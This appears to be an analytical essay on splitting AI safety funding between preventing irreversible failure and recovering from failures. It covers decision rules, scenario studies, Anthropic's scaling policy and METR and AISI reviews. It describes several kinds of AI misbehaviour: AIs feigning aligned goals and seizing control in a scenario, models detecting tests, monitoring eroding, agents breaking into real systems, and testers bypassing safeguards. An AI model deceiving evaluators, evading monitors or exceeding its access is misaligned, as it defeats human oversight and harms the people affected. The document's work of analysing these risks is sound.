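
| Rule | Assurance | Resilience | One-try loss | Many-try loss | Assurance, if it weakens resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, p = 2% | 2.2 | 7.8 | 36.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
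| Expected loss, p = 10% | 7.1 | 2.9 | 18.6 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Expected loss, p = 30% | 10 | 0 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| Worst case | 10 | 0 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Minimax regret | 9.1 | 0.9 | 14.2 | 2.1 | 7.8 |

The worst-case rule is hard to defend as a guide to a whole budget. An allocator who follows it would spend everything on assurance even if the chance of a one-try world were one in a million, or if 10 units of assurance could lower the one-try loss only from 50 to 49.9. The rule makes most sense when one outcome is so bad that the allocator would give up almost anything else to make it slightly less likely.

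Minimax regret takes both worlds into account, but its answer can change when options that nobody would have chosen are removed. Suppose a funder's charter caps spending on assurance at 9.5 units. The original answer, 9.1 units, is still allowed, but the rule now gives 8.7, because the best possible result in a one-try world is slightly worse, which shrinks every regret in that world.

Following either rule still amounts to assuming some odds. In this example, someone who follows minimax regret spends as if the chance of a one-try world were about 18%, and someone who follows the worst-case rule spends as if it were at least 23%.

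### Which inputs matter

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the expected-loss answer at 10%.

| Change | Units of assurance |
|---|---|
| None | 7.1 |
| Chance of a one-try world is 5% | 5.0 |
| Chance of a one-try world is 20% | 9.5 |
| One-try loss starts at 25 instead of 50 | 5.1 |
| Halving the one-try loss takes 10 units of assurance instead of 5 | 6.4 |
| Halving the one-try loss takes 2.5 units of assurance | 6.5 |
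| Halving the many-try loss takes 1.25 units of resilience instead of 2.5 | 7.0 |
| Halving the many-try loss takes 5 units of resilience | 10 |
| Assurance has no effect in a many-try world | 5.3 |
| Assurance weakens resilience | 4.0 |

When the chance of a one-try world, p, is low, the best split depends heavily on it. Each doubling of the odds, p/(1 − p), moves 2 of the 10 units into assurance, until the whole budget is there at p = 23%. Above 23%, a more precise estimate of p wouldn't change the split. Lohn's method gives a wide range for p, from 15% to 65%, but across that range the best amount to spend on assurance varies only from 8.5 to 10 units. Lohn also compares two groups that put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and 25%. If two funders disagreed that much about p, one should spend everything on resilience and the other everything on assurance.

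The one-try loss matters as much as the odds, but only its ratio to the other loss counts, as with the break-even probability.

How well assurance works has little effect on the answer within a fairly wide range. If assurance works twice as well, each unit does more good, but the allocator also needs fewer units to make the one-try world reasonably safe, and the two effects nearly cancel. They stop cancelling when assurance hardly works. If halving the one-try loss took 50 units, the answer would drop to 0.8, because no amount of assurance within the budget would help much.

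The last input in the table, whether assurance helps or hinders resilience, is probably the most neglected. People argue at length about the odds, but this input changes the answer by 3 units, as much as cutting the chance of a one-try world from 10% to under 4%. It is also easier to influence, since a laboratory can decide to share its test results with hospitals but can't choose how many tries humanity gets.

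In this example, avoiding the wrong extreme matters far more than finding the exact optimum. At 10%, the expected loss is 3.10 with the ideal split. It is 3.30 if the allocator spends 5 units on assurance and 3.26 if it spends 9, so any split between them is within about 6% of the best. Spending nothing on assurance raises the loss to 5.28, which is 70% worse than the best.

### When a mix beats an extreme

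The main reason to mix is that returns diminish. In the example, the first 5 units of assurance lower the one-try loss by 25, and the next 5 lower it by only 12.5. Suppose instead that every unit of assurance lowered the one-try loss by 3.75, and every unit taken from resilience raised the many-try loss by 0.22. Under the expected-loss rule, the allocator would then put everything into resilience if the chance of a one-try world was below the break-even probability of 5.5%, and everything into assurance if it was above.

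Projects that need a minimum size also favour an extreme allocation. If a secure test facility needs 6 units and half a facility is useless, an allocator with 10 units who gives 3 to assurance wastes those 3.

Even with diminishing returns, a mix is best in the example only when the chance of a one-try world is between about 0.9% and 23%. Outside that range, even the last unit of money does more good in the favoured kind of work than in the other.

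The size of the budget matters because a large one uses up the best opportunities. At 30%, the allocator should put the first 15 units into assurance. Beyond that, some spending on resilience becomes worthwhile, and the best split of 20 units is about 19 for assurance and 1 for resilience. At 10%, someone with a single unit should put all of it into resilience, which does slightly more good than assurance when nobody has spent anything on either.

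Few allocators are in that position, since others have usually spent something already. Suppose that other funders spend 8 units on assurance and 1 on resilience, and that a foundation with 1 unit thinks the chance of a one-try world is 10%. The ideal split for the whole 10 units is still 7.1 and 2.9. Here is what the foundation can do with its unit:

| The foundation's choice | Total assurance / resilience | Expected loss |
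|---|---|---|
| All to resilience | 8 / 2 | 3.13 |
| Divide it in the ideal proportions | 8.7 / 1.3 | 3.22 |
| All to assurance | 9 / 1 | 3.26 |

The foundation does best by putting everything into resilience, although it wants the field to spend most of its money on assurance.

But a marginal allocator shouldn't automatically fund whichever area has fewer units. If the foundation thought the chance of a one-try world was above 15%, it should add its unit to assurance, even though assurance already has 8 of the 9 units. The foundation also has to guess how other funders will react. If a government planned to pay for the same hospital repairs but drops the plan because the foundation is paying, the foundation has in effect funded whatever the government buys instead.

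### Looking for failures instead of an optimum

These calculations assume the formulas are right, but nobody knows how many units of assurance would halve the danger of a critical try, or whether a smooth curve describes it at all. Decision theorists speak of deep uncertainty when people can't agree on the odds, how the system works or how to value the results. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed an approach called robust decision making for such problems.

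The analyst starts with a plan instead of a forecast and tests it against many possible futures, each combining different assumptions, to find the futures where the plan fails and what they have in common. The analyst then changes the plan to fix those failures and tests it again. According to *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, preparing extensively for the one to three most likely scenarios is often futile in a system that changes in complex ways. Analysts instead generate thousands of scenarios and look for policies that perform well in almost all of them, partly by adapting as events unfold. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites an example from energy research, in which Mangin and colleagues applied the method to state support for nuclear programmes in Britain.

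This example applies a small version of the method to the ten-unit budget. The table below covers six futures, which differ in the chance of a one-try world and in whether assurance helps or weakens resilience. Each entry is a plan's extra expected loss compared with the best split for that future. We count a plan as failing if its extra loss is above 2.

| Future | 0 assurance / 10 resilience | 6 / 4 | 10 / 0 |
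|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, assurance helps | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 10%, assurance helps | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 30%, assurance helps | 9.7 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 2%, assurance weakens resilience | 0.0 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| 10%, assurance weakens resilience | 1.3 | 0.4 | 6.3 |
| 30%, assurance weakens resilience | 7.1 | 0.1 | 2.6 |

Each extreme fails in three of the six futures. Spending 6 units on assurance and 4 on resilience isn't the best split in any of them, but it never fails. An even split fails when the chance of a one-try world is 30% and assurance helps resilience, and a 7–3 split fails when the chance is 2% and assurance weakens resilience. An allocator who preferred the 7–3 split could try to prevent that weakening, for example by requiring assurance projects to give vetted defenders access to the models they test.

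However, this success depends on the choice of futures. If the chance of a one-try world is 65%, the top of the earlier range, the 6–4 split fails badly, with an extra loss of 5.5 when assurance helps. Leaving out the one-try world distorts the test even more. Spending everything on resilience is then the best plan whether or not assurance weakens resilience, so an analyst would find nothing wrong with it, even though it leaves humanity with a 50% chance of catastrophe at a critical try.

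This is a serious problem for AI, because people may be unable to list all the futures that matter. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can fully list the possible events, so the difficulty goes beyond assigning probabilities to known ones. It suggests that analysts systematically invent plausible catastrophes, then estimate each one's probability and the losses it would cause. Imagining more scenarios can widen the set, but nobody can prove that it is complete, so a plan that passes is robust only against the failures somebody thought of.

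### Twenty options for Europe

The most detailed attempt to test AI policies in this way comes from a European think tank. For the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness*, seven staff members started with more than forty policy options and kept the twenty that they expected to do well across five scenarios:

- Plateau: progress slows, and cheap open models spread widely.
- Big AI: a few companies dominate.
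- Arms Race: the United States and China compete, and safety suffers.
- Diplomacy: an incident or clear evidence of danger leads governments to cooperate.
- Takeoff: AI systems automate their own research and improve very quickly.

The seven evaluators independently scored each option for urgency, political tractability and difficulty, and noted the scenarios where it would be especially valuable or would do harm. They flagged an option as potentially controversial if at least three of them saw a significant downside in some scenario. They also gave extra weight to options that many of them ranked in their top ten.

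Several of the twenty options are clearly assurance or resilience measures. The evaluators rated public funding for the basic science of AI safety as critical in Arms Race, where companies in a hurry would neglect it, and as essential in Takeoff, where researchers must solve alignment before capabilities jump. They thought it still had some value in Plateau. AI-powered cyber defence also did well in every scenario. Many other options, such as unified capital markets and faster permits for data centres, aim mainly to make Europe richer and less dependent on others. An option performs well here if it strengthens Europe's position, which is a broader goal than avoiding a catastrophe.

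This is a much simpler exercise than robust decision making, with five stories and seven colleagues' judgments instead of thousands of simulated futures. The think tank acknowledges that the scores are subjective and don't capture how the options affect one another. The second limitation is awkward because the think tank also warns governments not to pick and choose. A joint European AI laboratory would need the new data centres, for example, and partial implementation might not deliver partial results. A government can use the exercise to draw up a shortlist, but not to decide how much to spend on each item or to learn which ones still work if the others fail.

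Whether the test includes a one-try world depends on how one reads Takeoff. The underlying scenarios come from *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which gives each of them two endings. One ending of Takeoff, "Loss of Control", is clearly a one-try world. In it, most advanced AIs have only pretended to share human goals while gaining control of economic, military and digital infrastructure. In early 2032, drones kill dozens of political and business leaders within 24 hours. The AIs have different goals, but they negotiate a compromise and build a single successor to carry it out. People resist from time to time but never regain control. By 2196 only 220 million humans are left, living comfortably in zones they may not leave.

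In Carlsmith's terms, this is a group of AIs with a coordination advantage. The events before it are the most instructive part. In 2029, terrorists use an AI model to help make a virus and release it at an airport, but intelligence agencies detect the plot and a lockdown contains the outbreak. Governments respond by tightening control of laboratories, monitoring wastewater and speeding up vaccines. As the many-try view predicts, people survive a terrible failure and learn from it, but what they learn about pathogens doesn't help them notice that their AIs are deceiving them. A small team at the leading company had suspected this deception two years earlier, but the company's executives had dismissed the concern.

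The other ending of Takeoff has the same history up to 2030 but leads to abundance, and the summary of the scenario in *AI Preparedness* is closer to that version. It describes breakthroughs, rapidly improving living conditions and human oversight that becomes "challenging". A measure can look good in one ending and bad in the other. The evaluators rated new European data centres as critical in Takeoff, but if the AIs are hiding their goals, more computing power may give them more to take over. The evaluators gave a single rating for both endings, so a reader can't tell which one they had in mind.

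The selection method also works against measures meant for a one-try world. The Centre for Future Generations kept measures that help in several scenarios, and acknowledges that it may have left out important ones that are highly specific to one scenario. A method for controlling AIs far smarter than people might be decisive in "Loss of Control" but of little use elsewhere, so this filter could exclude it however valuable it was. Counting the scenarios in which a measure helps also gives them equal weight, which assumes they are equally likely, and events may already have undermined that assumption. In "Plateau", agents still lose track of long tasks, but by July 2026 OpenAI had a model that could work alone for very long periods.

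The scenarios could be adapted to test this directly. The web edition of Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* builds them around two variables: how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. Whether people can reverse a failure comes up only in how some of the stories end. Adding it as a third variable would require evaluators to rate each measure separately for futures where people can recover and futures where they can't.

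### American studies of robust policy

The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, also looks for policies that hold up in a range of futures. Its *Converging Risks* (2026) draws on workshops with more than 300 participants and compares three views of what AI is, rather than telling stories about the future. People who hold the "mirage" view think AI is overhyped. Those who see it as a "normal technology" expect it to spread gradually through imperfect institutions, as electricity did. Those who see it as an "autonomous power" think AI systems could escape human control, with possibly existential consequences.

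This set allows for a one-try world, since people who hold the last view fear an irreversible failure. The report concentrates on the "normal technology" and "autonomous power" views and identifies some policies that several camps could support for different reasons: better measurement of AI capabilities, more transparency, and more expertise in government. These are close to no-regret measures. But agreement between the camps is a weak guide to dividing a budget, because only one camp may want the measures that matter most in a one-try world.

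The report recommends five questions for judging any proposal. The most useful one here is the last, which is whether evidence about a danger is likely to arrive before the danger is locked in, and whether anyone could make it arrive sooner. This is nearly the same as asking how many tries people get, and a government can answer it separately for each policy without settling what AI is. Evidence for a rule on AI fraud will arrive in time because victims will complain, but decisive evidence for a rule on systems that might disempower humanity could arrive only when the disaster happens.

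The Federation of American Scientists makes resilience the last of five pillars, after testing, controls on the technology itself, careful deployment and stronger defences against attack. It also says resilience shouldn't become an excuse for failing to prevent risks at their source. This ordering suits someone who thinks we may get only one try, but someone who expects many might object that it treats recovery as a last resort when recovery could provide most of the benefit.

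Jackson (2026), of RAND, argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience can give a country or company an advantage over its rivals. He compares developing advanced AI to a sprint, and the period that follows to a marathon in which countries accumulate AI's benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. Drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that complex systems inevitably have accidents, he expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal part of life. A country that loses the sprint could then win the marathon by handling those incidents better.

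Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up that gets advanced AI later than the winner but has 5% lower losses, and eventually overtakes it. Such a small reduction can matter because the net benefit is the difference between two large numbers. Suppose AI brings each country a benefit of 100 a year, and the winner loses 98 of that to incidents, for a net gain of 2 a year. With 5% lower losses, the runner-up gains 6.9 a year, and if it starts three years late, its total gain matches the winner's about 15 months after it starts. If the winner lost only 50 a year to incidents, the same 5% reduction would take 60 years to make up for the late start. The argument is therefore strongest in futures where AI does nearly as much harm as good.

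Jackson considers four scenarios, from one where the benefits of AI far outweigh the costs to an "AI firestorm" where the costs far outweigh the benefits. He places all four between radical abundance and human extinction, because he thinks those extremes have received too much attention. Even the firestorm stops short of global destruction, so none of the four is a one-try world. His conclusion that resilience is worthwhile holds for futures that people survive. It doesn't justify moving a country's money from assurance to resilience, because his scenarios leave out the futures where assurance matters most.

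In another RAND paper with a broader goal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to prioritize avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AGI takes, over winning the race to AGI or slowing it down. They also advise keeping as many long-term options open as possible. Like robust decision making, this strategy aims to avoid failure instead of finding the best outcome. But riding out a disaster is possible only if people are still in charge afterwards, so in a one-try world the strategy would depend entirely on the measures that work before the critical try.

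If Jackson is right that resilience makes a country more competitive, its government has a selfish reason to pay for it, since the country keeps most of the benefit. Assurance that prevents an irreversible failure protects rival countries just as much as the one that paid, so each has a reason to leave the cost to the others. A foundation that expects governments to accept Jackson's reasoning should therefore expect more money for resilience in the coming years, and may do more good by funding assurance. If governments ignore him, as he says the main national AI strategies have done so far, hospital networks may still need the foundation's help.

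## Judging real allocations and knowing when to change them

A funder that has chosen a mix still has to check that its spending matches that mix, and programme names are a poor guide. A grant for "AI safety" might pay for tests of an unreleased model or for a team that restores hospital networks. A stockpile of masks could save lives after an AI-assisted attack even if its buyers weren't thinking about AI.

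### Auditing a budget

An audit can start by listing every project with its cost, the world in which it would be useful, and what has to be true for it to work. The table does this for an imaginary foundation that spends $20 million a year.

| Project | Cost | Pays off in | Works only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing unreleased models for hidden goals | $6 million | Both worlds | Models don't disguise their behaviour |
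| Monitoring AI agents inside laboratories | $4 million | Both worlds | Models don't disguise their behaviour |
| Campaign for a licensing law | $3 million | One-try world | Legislators pass it in time |
| Software repairs for hospitals | $3 million | Many-try world | Hospitals install the repairs |
| Backups and recovery plans | $2 million | Many-try world | Staff can carry out the plans |
| Conferences and fellowships | $2 million | Unclear | Participants go on to do useful work |

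The foundation might tell its board that it spends $13 million on the one-try world and $15 million on the many-try world. Those figures add up to $28 million because they count the tests and the monitoring twice. A clearer report would list $10 million for both worlds, $3 million for the one-try world only, $5 million for the many-try world only and $2 million that nobody can classify.

The last column shows a less obvious kind of double counting. A model that disguises its behaviour could get past both testing and monitoring, so counting them as two separate layers of defence overstates the protection they give. Also, nothing in the foundation's budget would help in a one-try world where models deceive people and legislators fail to act. The foundation could fill part of that gap by funding research on how to contain a model that people assume to be hostile.

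*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* similarly lists the conditions that Google DeepMind's safety plan depends on. AI capabilities must not jump unexpectedly, and once dangerous capabilities appear, developers must have enough time to work out protections. Somebody must also know which level of capability is dangerous and have tests that can detect it. The essay argues for plans whose parts depend on different conditions, so that some still work if others fail.

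Suppose three independent conditions are each 80% likely to hold. A plan that needs all three has a 51% chance of working. If a plan has three parts that each need a different condition, the chance that at least one part works is 99%. But if a single surprise could break all three conditions at once, the second plan would be little better than any one of its parts.

### What public figures reveal

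Outsiders can audit few real budgets this precisely. The budget of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a good example of one they can't. AISI describes itself in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, it tests models before and after deployment, helps developers strengthen their safeguards, funds research through its Alignment Project, and works with the National Cyber Security Centre on threats and resilience.

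We can't tell from these descriptions how much effort goes to assurance and how much to resilience. Even a full list of salaries might not be enough, because the same test of a model's hacking ability can help a developer decide which safeguards to improve and help a government decide which networks to defend.

Philanthropic budgets are hard to split too. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and AI resilience, without specifying how much would go to each. It described resilience broadly enough to include some of what we have called assurance. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, runs separate programmes for AI and for pandemic preparedness, so adding up only its AI grants misses work that would help against an AI-designed pathogen.

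Nobody can say with confidence what share of the world's safety money goes to resilience. A foundation that wants to correct an imbalance will do better to choose one danger, such as attacks on hospitals, and ask the main funders in that area what they are paying for.

Companies make some of their largest safety decisions outside any safety budget. In October 2026, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei called these ordinary business and replied with a list of choices that had cost the company money, such as adopting strict biological safeguards, delaying its Mythos model, and giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

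An auditor needs the items on both lists, though neither list is a budget. Delaying a model may cost more than an entire safety team, though it appears in no account as safety spending. A company that doubles its safety staff while greatly speeding up its AI research may leave people less safe. The gift of stock is harder to judge, because its value for safety depends on what the fund buys.

### Anthropic's scenarios and its commitment to pause

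In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that its research should cover scenarios ranging from those where AI is easy to make safe to those where it is extremely difficult. In the optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are roughly enough. The intermediate ones need much more work. In the pessimistic ones, nobody can solve the problem in time, so Anthropic's job would be to show this and raise the alarm. Anthropic gave no odds for the scenarios and hoped to learn from later evidence which one was real.

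The scenarios differ in how hard alignment is, which is a separate question from how many tries people get. A moderate amount of assurance might be enough if alignment is easy, even with only one try. If alignment is hard but there are many tries, resilience might give people time to solve it. An auditor would have to ask Anthropic about both the difficulty of alignment and the number of tries.

The Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic introduced the same year, set out what the company would do as evidence arrived. If a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic would add matching safeguards, and it would pause development and deployment if it could not. This worked for the nearest level, whose safeguards Anthropic had described in detail and activated for the relevant models in May 2025. They included filters that block dangerous chemical and biological content. But Anthropic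 had left the higher levels largely undefined.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests had turned out much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but these results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

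Anthropic also said that governments had been slow to act and that no company alone could provide some of the strongest safeguards. It cited RAND's conclusion that nobody can currently protect a model's weights from the most capable state hackers.

The old commitment was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones. The policy also discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could lead to expensive safeguards or a pause.

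Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections whatever its competitors do, but lists many stronger ones only as recommendations for the whole industry. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of non-binding safety goals. Williams and Freund were sceptical of the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it would break. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks.

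Anthropic's main argument is that a company that pauses alone may be overtaken by a less careful one. Suppose the company's model would have a 10% chance of failing at the critical try without a pause and 6% with one, while the competitor's would have a 16% chance. Pausing then lowers the risk only if the chance of being overtaken is below 40%. But Williams and Freund point out that a pause might also persuade governments to act, which could justify it even if the chance of being overtaken is higher.

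They also suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its roadmap. This would help an auditor, because outsiders could check the promise and Anthropic could keep it whatever anyone else did. Thresholds are harder to check when they keep changing. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions between February and July, as many as in the preceding two and a half years. Some may be improvements, but after each one outsiders have to learn a new standard before they can judge whether the company has met it.

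### Matching the work to the political will

Whether a safety project can succeed also depends on how much time and support it will get. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts strategies by the political will they need. (Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.)

| Plan | Who is willing to act | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | Spend about 10 years on safety while AI develops slowly |
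| B | The US government | Secure a lead of 1–3 years for focused safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | Use its lead of 2–9 months for alignment work, then hand much of the work to AI |
| D | A small team inside a company | Reduce risk with limited computing power and little support from the company |
| E | Almost nobody | Try to increase political will |

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He still recommends that most effort go to Plans C and D, which depend heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

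By his estimates, a campaign that moved one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the risk of takeover by 0.68 points. A technical project that lowered the risk by 2 points under Plan D would reduce overall risk by the same amount if Plan D had a 34% chance of happening. The choice between political and technical work therefore depends on what a particular group can achieve.

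Drawing on the plans, the audit could add a column for how much political will each project needs. A ten-year research programme suits Plan A but is of little use under Plan C unless it produces something within months. The imaginary foundation's licensing campaign needs a government willing to act, while the foundation's tests could help under Plan C or D if a company gave the testers access. The plans only cover takeover, though, so a funder that relied on them alone might neglect cyberattacks and pandemics.

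A plan can also allow for its forecast being wrong. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a rough draft of what a responsible company should do under Plan C. The draft includes many notes on which decisions should change if events don't go as expected. Funders could add similar notes to their largest grants.

### Whether assurance money buys assurance

Testing provides assurance only if it would probably have revealed a dangerous model and someone would have acted on the result. A laboratory can spend millions on tests that every model would pass, including dangerous ones.

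METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report (METR, 2026). It agreed that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how its models were used, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report.

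Anthropic's August report raised the estimated risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. But they thought this was mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

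The protection that comes from weak capabilities disappears as models improve, so the same safety budget can leave much more risk. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being misaligned, a 2% chance of being capable of causing a catastrophe and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards. The overall risk is 0.2%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, including spending on safety, the risk is 5%, or 25 times as high.

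The October review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had much more access. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)*, published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

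Greater access gave METR better evidence, but outsiders could check less of it. A government that pays for reviews like METR's could ask that a second group see the redacted material, so that the public would not have to rely on one reviewer's judgment.

The August report also shows how an auditor could look for double counting within an argument. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour in general. It supports this with four claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and alignment tests. Each claim by itself supports only the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

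Suppose the odds of misalignment start at even and each claim cuts them to a third. If the four claims are independent, the chance of misalignment falls to 1.2%. If they all share one blind spot and together are worth no more than one claim, it falls only to 25%. The true figure is probably in between, since the claims draw on different evidence but may all depend on people's ability to notice when a model is behaving badly.

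One possible blind spot, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, when tested by AISI, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspects a test may still behave the same way everywhere, but a good result can't show whether it does.

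Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned. A test catches 80% of misaligned models that don't suspect it and 10% of those that do, and never flags an aligned one. If no model suspected the test, passing would lower the chance of misalignment from 20% to about 5%. If models suspected it 96% of the time, the laboratory would pay the same for the test, but passing would lower the chance only to about 18%.

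Developers commonly use one AI to monitor another by reading its actions and the written reasoning it uses to plan them. AISI warned in May 2026 that this kind of oversight would probably erode unless people intervened. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties it depends on are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. A laboratory that spends the same amount on monitoring next year as this year may therefore get less effective oversight.

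People can measure safeguards against misuse more directly, by attacking them. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's testers needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules but several hours for a model of the next generation, roughly a 40-fold improvement. They still found a way past every system. A funder can conclude that the extra work made attacks take more time and effort, but not that it prevented them.

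### Whether resilience money buys resilience

Suppose a foundation spends $3 million on a security tool for 300 hospitals, or $10,000 each. If only 120 install the tool and 60 of those repair the flaws it finds, the foundation has spent $50,000 for each hospital made safer. It should also check how long a hospital takes to restore its records in an unannounced drill, because a recovery plan can be as uninformative as a test that every model passes. If the plan promises one day and the drill takes nine, the foundation has found a problem that it could not have seen in a list of grants.

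The incidents of 2026 provide a few real measurements. Anthropic's models broke into real systems in four cases during misconfigured hacking tests. By 30 July, the company had found three of these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of the models' work. The search had missed some transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff discovered the missing transcripts in August while collecting material to share with METR, and found in them the fourth case, from January.

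Anthropic took about seven months to detect a break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6, and by then it had already built Mythos 5. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other cases as serious. That result is reassuring, but the company's own search had missed the break-in, which it found while preparing for an outside review.

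Recovery also depends on identifying the right cause. According to criticisms quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that claim. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better security would be enough if a misconfiguration were the whole cause, but the alignment problems are also a reason to spend money on improving how the company trains its models.

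### Triggers for moving effort

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after agents in one of them acted against real people, an incident it reported in August. It said that before resuming them it would make three changes, which people could check: controlling internet access more tightly, monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidering how it designed them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI had made these changes by 1 October and could resume most of its testing.

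Other allocators can likewise choose in advance what observation would make them move money and what they would then do. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Observation | Example of a threshold | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter intervals between releases | Twice in a row, a developer starts using a stronger model before correcting serious failures in the last one | Pay for faster detection, and press for assurance work before the next model |
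| Failures found only after deployment | Three of the last five serious failures | Replace the tests that missed them and expand incident response |
| Tests losing their power to inform | Testers find fewer than half of the flaws that colleagues deliberately planted | Stop treating a pass as strong evidence, and move money to containment and the study of models' internal workings |
| Defenders falling behind attackers | For six months, critical repairs take longer than attackers need to exploit a flaw | Release an emergency repair fund and give defenders earlier access to new models |

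As with the escaped AIs in Carlsmith's example, the interval between releases matters only relative to the time people need to correct a failure. If a developer needs three months to correct one and releases a new model every six weeks, two more models may come out with the same problem, which strengthens the case for assurance. Public release dates may also mislead people about how much time they have. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI warns that risks are now emerging earlier, while developers are still building their systems. The time available for correction should therefore be counted from when a company first uses a model internally.

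Small numbers of failures can mislead too. Suppose that developers normally miss one serious failure in ten before deployment. By chance, they would miss at least two of the next five serious failures about 8% of the time, and at least three about 0.9% of the time. Two misses would be a good reason to investigate, and three would be a good reason to move money. But better monitoring will also reveal failures that people used to overlook, so the funder should first check whether monitoring has improved.

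If tests stop being informative, buying more of them will achieve little. The money should go to methods that still work when a model detects signs that it is being observed, such as restricting what the model can reach. If nobody has a method that works, extra spending on assurance will help little until researchers find one. The developer then has a strong reason to hold the model back, and a funder has a stronger case for funding resilience against failures that people could survive.

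The fourth trigger depends on figures that governments seldom publish. In *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*, Collins (2026) reported such a warning from Kanishka Narayan in October. That warning is a good reason to start measuring, but it doesn't show whether the gap is growing. If hospitals need 40 days to repair a critical flaw and attackers need 60 to exploit it, the hospitals have 20 days to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 25 days, the hospitals are exposed for 15 days, even if they work as fast as before.

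The person who would bear the burden of a response is also a poor choice to decide whether a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's old policy had this weakness, and METR's doubts about the early-warning threshold show that even well-informed people may be unable to tell. A rule could therefore treat a threshold as crossed unless an independent reviewer can show otherwise. This would cause more false alarms, so it suits minor, reversible responses, such as an extra month of tests, better than a long halt to development.

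Moving effort takes time and money. A foundation that has promised its whole budget for three years can't respond to new evidence, so the imaginary foundation might keep $2 million of its $20 million uncommitted. It also needs a stricter condition for moving money back, or it could break up teams each year that it hired the year before. If it shifts funds when developers miss three of five failures, it might wait until they miss no more than one of the next ten before moving them back.

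Finally, a funder can test its triggers on past events. A rule about failures found after deployment, even if it also covered internal tests, would not have been triggered by Anthropic's January incident until August, because nobody knew about the incident before then. For the rule to work sooner, the funder would have needed to pay someone to search the transcripts.
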